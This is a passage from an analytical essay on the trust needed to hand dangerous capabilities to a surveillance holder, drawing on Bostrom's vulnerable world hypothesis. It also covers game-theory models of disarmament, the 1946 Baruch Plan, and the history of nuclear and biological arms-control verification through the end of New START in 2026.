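A single holder's internal safeguards may also fail together. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system to work only when several independent parties give permission. If three parties each had a 10 per cent chance a year of agreeing to an abuse, and decided independently, the chance of all three agreeing would be only 0.1 per cent a year. If the same faction had appointed all three, the chance might be close to 10 per cent.

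Irreversible abuse raises *C*. Bostrom fears that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government could not escape by moving abroad. If one year of misrule does as much harm as *D*, ten years make *C* ten times *D*, and a century makes it 100 times *D*, which lowers the limit on *q* to 0.01 per cent.

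Technology could make misrule harder to end. In a note, Bostrom observes that a ruler who kills much of his own population today risks revolt and economic collapse, but that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He thinks a ruler with these technologies would usually also have less reason to kill, because they would let him stay in power and grow rich without doing so.

But some of the disasters a handover is meant to prevent are permanent too. If the germ in Bostrom's example could kill everyone, *D* would be at least as large as the harm any tyrant could do, and the comparison would again depend on which is more likely.

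### How much trust two rivals need

Rival states have a different problem, because each must choose without knowing what the other will do. Each can cooperate, for example by giving up a weapon, or refuse. As an illustration, suppose the value to a state is *R* = 4 if both cooperate, *T* = 3 if it exploits a rival that has disarmed, *P* = 2 if both refuse, and *S* = 0 if it disarms and the rival exploits it. Because *R* is greater than *T*, the state would rather cooperate with its rival than exploit it.

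Let *t* be the state's trust in its rival, expressed as the probability that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth *tR* + (1 − *t*)*S* on average, and refusing is worth *tT* + (1 − *t*)*P*. Cooperation pays if *t* is at least

(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

*P* − *S* is what the state loses by cooperating with a cheat instead of refusing, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by cooperating with an honest rival. With the values above, the minimum trust is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds.

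Changing the payoffs can help cooperation as much as increasing trust. If early warning gives the state time to rearm before a cheating rival can attack, *S* might rise from 0 to 1, and the minimum trust falls to one-half. A penalty for cheating that lowers *T* from 3 to 2 has the same effect. With both changes, the minimum falls to one-third. But if being exploited meant conquest, and *S* were −10, the state would need to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. If *T* were above *R*, no amount of trust would be enough, because a state that prefers domination does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever its rival does.

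Even a peaceful rival will refuse to cooperate if it is too afraid. Suppose a state thinks it 80 per cent likely that its rival is peaceful, and 80 per cent likely that a peaceful rival would be confident enough to disarm. The probability of cooperation is then 64 per cent, just below the two-thirds the state needs, so it refuses. If the rival reasons the same way, two peaceful states keep their weapons out of the distrust that Hobbes called diffidence.

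Two-thirds is far less than the 99 per cent that a single holder needed. The rivals have a lot to gain because they are already in an arms race, which is worth only half as much to them as cooperation. People who face a 1 per cent yearly risk from dispersed holders have much less to gain from a handover, so they should demand a more trustworthy holder.

### Whether the danger is real

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise as soon as a draft of Bostrom's paper appeared. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups can do more damage to the world than they once could. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of lethality. The index rose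 steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 was as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Kelly gave no evidence for his claim and Sandberg's comparison was a social media post, so neither settles the matter. Still, Hanson is right that people who say the danger is already growing should be able to show it.

This objection need not defeat Bostrom's argument, because the argument is about discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have no reason to fear it until they learned enough chemistry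 to start a blaze that consumed everything. He proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such discoveries are extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic, and leaves open which hypothesis is correct.

A single holder has to be more trustworthy if it is uncertain whether the dangerous technology will ever exist. Bostrom says that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the technology will ever exist, the expected risk from 10,000 dispersed holders falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, and the limits on *q* fall to 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. The holder's power to abuse its position does not shrink in the same way, because a tyrant can still use a surveillance system built against a weapon that never appears.

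Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a worldwide surveillance system after the danger became obvious, although waiting until then would be safer. The system would take years to build, and a vulnerability might come with only days or hours of warning. He raises the possibility of building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Hanson objects more generally that extreme cases make bad policy. He argues that it is very hard to weigh unlikely catastrophes that call for more government against unlikely catastrophes that more government would cause, and complains that Bostrom looked for new examples of only the first kind.

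### Whether the remedy is worse

Tabarrok gives examples of the kind of catastrophe that Hanson found missing. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres or famines that states caused within their own borders, and he expects a global surveillance state to repeat them on a larger scale. He guesses that at least 15 per cent of humanity would resist such a state, so killing its opponents could amount to devastation by Bostrom's definition. This assumes that the state would kill nearly everyone who resisted, which even very harsh governments have rarely needed to do. Tabarrok is more convincing when he argues that the state would want dangerous technology for itself. It would need weapons to put down revolts and AI to watch everyone, and it would have reason to suppress any invention that threatened its lead.

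He also accuses Bostrom of confusing the power to reduce a risk with the will to do so. Most governments still subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders, though they already have the power to stop. A handover makes it easier for the holder to prevent harm, but we can't infer from it how low *q* is. Bostrom has no real answer, because he describes what a holder would have to be able to do and says little about its motives.

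Tabarrok would rather rely on many independent inventors to find antidotes, such as cheap vaccines against engineered germs. His model assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote and that inventors usually find it in time. In Bostrom's worst cases, inventors do not find an antidote in time, because attack stays easier than defence however far technology advances.

Critics sometimes attribute a broader claim to Bostrom than he makes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that Bostrom calls universal surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of a biological technology could kill billions. His argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. But a government could use the same cameras to catch bomb-makers and dissidents, so the narrow power would give it most of what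 it needed for a broader one.

Repression might even create the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković gives no estimate of the effect's size. If he is right, though, *p* depends partly on how the holder behaves. For example, a police state that stopped nine out of ten attackers would not reduce the number of successful attacks if its cruelty produced ten times as many attackers.

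Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to restrict. Tabarrok, though hostile to a global state, accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could help. Bostrom likewise suggests starting with partial measures. For example, governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These companies could still abuse their position, but they would have no army and a government could close them down. If the worst they could do were a tenth of *D*, people facing the original 1 per cent risk would be better off with them as long as *q* was below about 10 per cent.

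## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. The United States would eventually give up its own bombs, provided that nobody else could build any. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. The Soviet Union did not accept the proposal and tested its own bomb in 1949.

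Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed international ownership of atomic energy after about seven weeks' work, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

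### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started with the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They abandoned it because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy involve most of the same steps. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium. If countries may own such reactors, an inspector who finds one still has to discover what its owner intends to do with the plutonium.

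Inspection would also be an enormous job. A single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. But the best scientists were unlikely to want a career in auditing and policing.

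Barnard and colleagues thought rivalry between nations was a worse problem than any of this. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme itself, much as fear gives a man reason to strike first in Hobbes's account. Inspectors would make the suspicion worse, because each question they asked a foreign engineer would challenge his country's good faith. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security while nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. They had no record against which to test this judgement about human behaviour, because no international nuclear inspectorate existed until 1957.

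### What the Authority would own

The 1946 plan would have allowed only an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to mine uranium. Owning a mine would itself be an offence for anyone else, so opening one would be a "red light" whatever the owner said it was for. Uranium suited this approach because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from that material. The Authority alone would therefore mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that made plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. The research was meant to keep the Authority ahead of anyone who tried to cheat.

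Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs until someone removed it. The consultants guessed that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power station into a few weapons. Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. Other scientists soon criticised it, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe report that it has never worked as the consultants hoped. Without effective denaturing, many of the "safe" power stations would have belonged on the dangerous list.

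Some inspection would remain, but much of it would happen in the course of other work. Engineers who came to advise on a leased reactor would see how its operators were using it. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let the Authority in.

Countries would also have to trust the organisation that owned all this. The consultants wanted a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it, and they wanted to centralise only what security required. Any military guard at its plants would be little more than a token, so a host country could easily seize them. For protection, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. The country that seized them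 would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. This arrangement could not prevent a seizure, but it would give other countries time to respond, so they would need to trust their rivals and the Authority much less.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch opened his speech of 14 June 1946, known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he kept the Authority but shifted mining and refining towards private industry. If so, he weakened the consultants' best argument, because a privately owned uranium mine would no longer be a warning in itself.

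Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block such a decision. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates liked the speech but privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the clause meaningless, since the other signatories could act against a violator, and even go to war, whatever the Council decided. To Soviet officials, however, the clause meant that a Council dominated by America's allies could vote to punish their country.

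The order of steps mattered more. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message to two fellow Australian politicians, Evatt reproduced Baruch's statement that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

Baruch inherited much of this order, though critics often blame him for it. Barnard and colleagues had already insisted that control of raw materials come first, and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. They also required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. They thought diplomats should negotiate the timetable, because it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work once they had.

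### What Gromyko proposed instead

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that every country first promise not to make or use atomic weapons. Under his proposal, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June, countries would destroy their existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. *Soviet's Proposal*, another newspaper account, reports that Gromyko asked why anyone should stockpile the weapons if all agreed to use atomic energy only for mankind's benefit. He wanted to keep the veto and have each state punish violators within its own borders.

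| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys uranium deposits and takes control of raw materials | All countries agree to ban atomic weapons |
| What the Soviet Union gives up | Secrecy about its uranium and laboratories early on, then any chance of its own bomb | The right to build a bomb, with little outside checking |
| What the United States gives up | Some scientific information early on; its plants and bombs in later stages | All its bombs within three months |
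| Punishment | International, with no veto | By each state at home, or by the Security Council, subject to veto |
| Who is exposed meanwhile | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its sites while America still has bombs | The United States, which has disarmed without knowing whether others are building bombs |

Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The United States would take some risk too, since it could not take back knowledge it had shared. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five. But the bombs and factories would stay on American soil for most of the transition, so the United States would still be ahead if the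 plan broke down.

Gromyko's sequence was in one respect worse for the United States than Baruch's was for the Soviet Union. Almost nothing in it would have revealed a secret bomb programme, and the Soviet Union already had one. At the end of July he told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions after all, but that no inspection could guarantee peace. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his argument that only co-operation among nations could do so. He was taking the trust-first view, though his government showed little sign of trusting anyone.

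The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a news story from the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission's report made the weapons ban part of a comprehensive control treaty, despite Gromyko's demand for an early ban. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto. In later talks, Soviet delegates offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but the two sides still could not agree on what the controls should be.

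### Mistrust and its rivals as explanations

Mistrust was growing. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced American support for sharing anything. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice. Inspectors might also reveal the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. This fear had some basis, because several American generals then favoured a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have reassured the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

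But the talks might have failed even if each side had believed the other's promises. After August 1945, Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb, and historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin preferred having the bomb to a world in which nobody had it, more trust would not have changed his choice.

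Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The second remark makes it harder to tell why Stalin would have refused. He may have wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, which would be a conflict of interest, or he may have refused because he expected Truman to keep his, which would be distrust. He may also have had both motives, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

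Many American officials did not want to give up the monopoly. With the army shrinking, they relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and they hoped it would also give them leverage in diplomacy. Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to one with further concessions, because they expected American dominance in atomic weapons to last for decades. By the middle of 1946 the administration had largely given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government was doing much the same.

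Secrecy helped keep American confidence high. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, whereas two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. Groves's estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of world output. Few officials knew enough to challenge him. Secrecy also concealed how small the American arsenal was. A military plan of January 1946 was based on 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and the true number shocked Truman a year later. The advantage that the government was refusing to trade away was therefore smaller, and would end sooner, than most of its members believed.

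Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their view, clearer thinking in Washington or a better negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in late 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating, or if the two countries had been equally strong. They also stress that this is one case, and that a single large shock might have changed its outcome. That is consistent with overdetermination, because a shock such as Stalin's death could have removed several causes at once. A single case cannot show how often distrustful states will fail to agree, so the episode is more useful as evidence of how particular obstacles arose.

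### The need for trust during the transition

One of those obstacles concerns when trust is needed. Once fully in place, the plan was supposed to work between countries that trusted each other very little. An illegal mine would give early warning, and a country that seized a plant would gain no quick advantage. In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to disarm, early warning and a penalty for cheating together reduced the minimum trust needed from two-thirds to one-third. The Authority might have had a similar effect once it had plants in many countries.

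Reaching that point would have taken years. If the Soviet Union had revealed its laboratories and handed over its uranium while the United States kept its bombs, it would have been worse off than if it had never joined. If betrayal at this stage were worth −2 to the Soviet Union instead of 0, and the other values in that example stayed the same, it would need to be 80 per cent sure of American good faith. So the safeguards meant to replace trust would have arrived only after the period when the weaker side needed trust most. An institutions-first approach faces this problem whenever a rival has time to exploit the delay before the institutions are built.

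Barnard and colleagues wrote that it would be unwise to undertake the plan without some valid hope that countries would carry it through in good faith. They offered the United States its continuing lead as insurance in case that hope proved false, but had nothing comparable for other countries. They admitted that as long as the plants stood only in the United States, other countries could find security only in America's peaceful intentions or in secret atomic programmes of their own.

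## Inspection as a substitute for trust

The consultants of 1946 believed that inspectors could not make countries safe as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. Governments never agreed to international ownership, but many later accepted inspection, so there is now evidence to test that belief. Inspectors have watched the superpowers destroy missiles and have checked that South Africa gave up its bombs. But inspectors also visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s without detecting that it was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

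### How verification works

Verification means gathering evidence, by inspection or monitoring, that a party is keeping to agreed rules. It usually starts with a declaration. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, what nuclear material it has and where. The agency's inspectors then monitor the material by weighing and sampling it, sealing containers and installing cameras. They detect missing material largely by comparing what they find with the plant's records. If the records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find only 90, they ask where the rest went. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb and tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

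Other governments have to respond to what inspectors find. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a punishment. In 1992 the agency's analysts found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two waste sites. After a decade of negotiations and broken agreements, it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

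Inspection reduces how much a government must trust its rival before entering an agreement, but only if the government believes the inspectors. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or cheating, and that good inspectors would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time. If they report nothing wrong, the probability that the rival is honest rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If the government also thinks there is an even chance that the inspectors are incompetent or bribed and would miss everything, the same report raises the probability only to about 63 per cent. A state that needed to be two-thirds sure of its rival, as in the earlier example, would accept the agreement in the first case but not in the second.

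Doubts about whether violations will be punished weaken deterrence in the same way. If a government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of being caught cheating, but expects other governments to act on only half the violations they learn of, it will put its chance of punishment at 40 per cent.

### Why proof of compliance can endanger a state

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute states' refusal to limit weapons to the risk that inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons will also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. States often say they refuse because the other side would cheat, but Coe and Vaynman argue that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

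In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. During each short period the first state can pay a cost *k* to try for a new weapon, with a probability λ of success. If the attempt fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. *G* is what the new weapon would be worth to the first state, compared with being caught and punished. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, an agreement can deter secret cheating if

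[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the other side detects it. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state must be able to detect about 17 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, it must be able to detect about 44 per cent. Countries with skilled nuclear engineers therefore need closer monitoring, because their attempts are more likely to succeed. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when everyone already has a hundred.

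A second condition limits how much access the watching state can have. The more it learns, the better it would do in a war, and at some point it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires more access than this limit allows, no agreement is possible. The problem disappears when satellites and spies can detect cheating without the other side's help. It is also much milder for a country whose reactors belong to civilian firms and whose newspapers already report most of what an inspector would see than for a military government with secret factories.

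Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that monitoring still requires trust, although they write that sufficient monitoring removes the need for it. The state that admits inspectors has to trust its rival not to exploit what the inspectors learn. An independent inspectorate could help by reporting only whether the state had complied, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that both sides would then have to trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep out spies.

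### Limits on warships and missiles

The great powers limited large warships between the world wars without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weak. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against German attack. It opposed inspections partly because ministers feared that France would stop believing this promise if it saw how few supplies the British forces had.

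Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. The superpowers could limit missiles in fixed silos under the SALT I agreement of 1972 because satellites could count the silos. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller and travelled on trucks, often at night, so an agreement on them needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

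The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, including a permanent watch on one missile factory in each country. The United States devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was making other concessions too, decided that its generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some cheating would still have been possible, but each side expected to learn enough about the other without revealing much about itself.

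The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side present. The inspection rights lasted thirteen years, until 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Russia denied the charge and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. In 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile, but American officials replied that they could not judge a missile's range by looking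 at it. Inspections of Russian factories and bases might have helped, but the right to conduct them had ended eighteen years earlier. The United States left the treaty that August, which also released Russia from it.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the uranium at its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha. They counted what Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site, and Iraq was building secret enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors were not looking for these, because in practice they went only to places Iraq had declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also hurried to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the inspectors had been counting, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

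Defeat forced Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers. In June 1991 one team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The IAEA responded to its earlier failure with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at a day's notice or less, and can take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but acceptance is voluntary. Inspectors still need some idea of where to look in a large country, and they often get it from a foreign intelligence service.

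While inspectors searched for weapons in post-war Iraq, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid his weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety. Most of the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such places, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that inspectors would endanger the regime.

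Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. American officials took its refusals as evidence that it still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. They are convincing about Saddam's motives but less so about America's. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they made more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States still invaded. The inspectors' access was recent and Iraqi cooperation was incomplete, so a sceptic could still doubt their findings. But an inspected state also has to believe that others will leave it alone if it passes, and Saddam had little reason to believe this because removing him had been declared American policy since 1998.

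South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, but as the Cold War ended its government decided they were a liability. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993. The inspectors therefore had to judge whether a country that had once hidden an arsenal was now declaring all its uranium.

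Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used the old operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. At first, some uranium seemed to be missing. South Africa supplied more records and let the inspectors interview staff and visit almost any site they asked to see. The agency eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. An audit of old records could not rule out a small error or a small hidden stock, but South Africa's openness made a large deception much less likely. The country had little to lose by being open because it had no bombs left to protect. Its government had already decided to disarm for other reasons, and the inspections confirmed that decision.

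Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They chose cases that differed in period, weapons and type of state, which makes a coincidence less likely. Estimating how often the trade-off prevents agreements would require studying many more weapons, including those that nobody managed to limit.

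### Technology with civilian uses

Jane Vaynman later attempted such a survey with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. For each of 24 kinds of military technology, they examined how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also examined how widely armed forces and industry use each technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors will see.

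| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or tightly restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, space weapons: almost no agreements |

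On this view, intrusive nuclear inspection has been possible partly because nuclear technology is separate from most other industry. Inspectors can study a reactor and learn little about a country's tanks or radios, but to look for banned software they might have to examine computers throughout the armed forces and the economy.

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later agreed on SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the Soviet Union's separation of its missiles from its space programme. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union then used the same rockets and launch pads for both. By the early 1970s it kept missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from large, well-known centres, so satellite photographs were much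 easier to interpret. Counting the silos still required good satellites, so both changes may have been necessary.

The survey covers far more technologies than the earlier case studies, but Vaynman and Volpe had to judge for themselves how recognisable or widespread each one was. Only two technologies fell into the most favourable group, and each did so for only part of its history. The pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small to show how much technology affects the chance of an agreement compared with politics.

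Biology combines military secrecy with a huge civilian industry. Germs are microscopic, and a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

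The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not check. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

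Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, said he had believed the United States was secretly running a similar programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them disused or converted to other work. If his account is true, inspections might have weakened one of the programme's justifications years earlier. But they might not have stopped the programme, since the Soviet Union could have hidden a laboratory more easily than a missile factory.

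Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Both objections fit the theory, because the draft gave inspectors too little access to reassure the United States about other countries, but more access to American sites than it wanted to allow.

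### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore gave each side up to eighteen inspections a year, and in some of them the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

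Those inspections had stopped long before the treaty ended. The two countries suspended them during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that it could not admit American inspectors while NATO governments openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. His objection reflected the security side of the trade-off, though the suspension may also have been a convenient way to put pressure on Washington. Russia also stopped sending data about its forces, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), but both countries said they were still observing the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each had to use its own intelligence to judge whether the other was doing so.

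Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept. He called New START a "bad deal" and wanted a new treaty that included China, while Russia said that Britain and France should be covered too. In talks in Abu Dhabi on the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore a military channel suspended in 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for early negotiations, but it dismissed the idea of observing the old limits informally.

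No negotiations had begun by the autumn. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States, telling the state news agency that Washington wanted to use its spare nuclear capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

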